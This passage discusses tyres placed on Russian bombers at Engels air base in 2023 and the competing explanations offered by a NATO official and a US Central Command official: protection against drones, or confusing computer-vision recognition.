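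The best-known possible wartime case used tyres rather than a computed pattern. In 2023, satellite pictures showed them on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official said at the time that they were probably meant to protect against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on wings as an example of something that makes an aircraft hard for computer-vision models to recognise. Both statements are outside interpretations of Russia's purpose, and neither came with measurements.

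Both explanations could be true, since a tyre could absorb some of a blast and also break up the outline of a wing. If tyres do confuse software, they do it by hiding and interrupting familiar shapes, so the crew placing them doesn't need to know how the model works. Tyres are also cheap, and a ground crew can move them in minutes. But the crew has to remove them before the aircraft can take off, so they can disguise a bomber only while it is parked.
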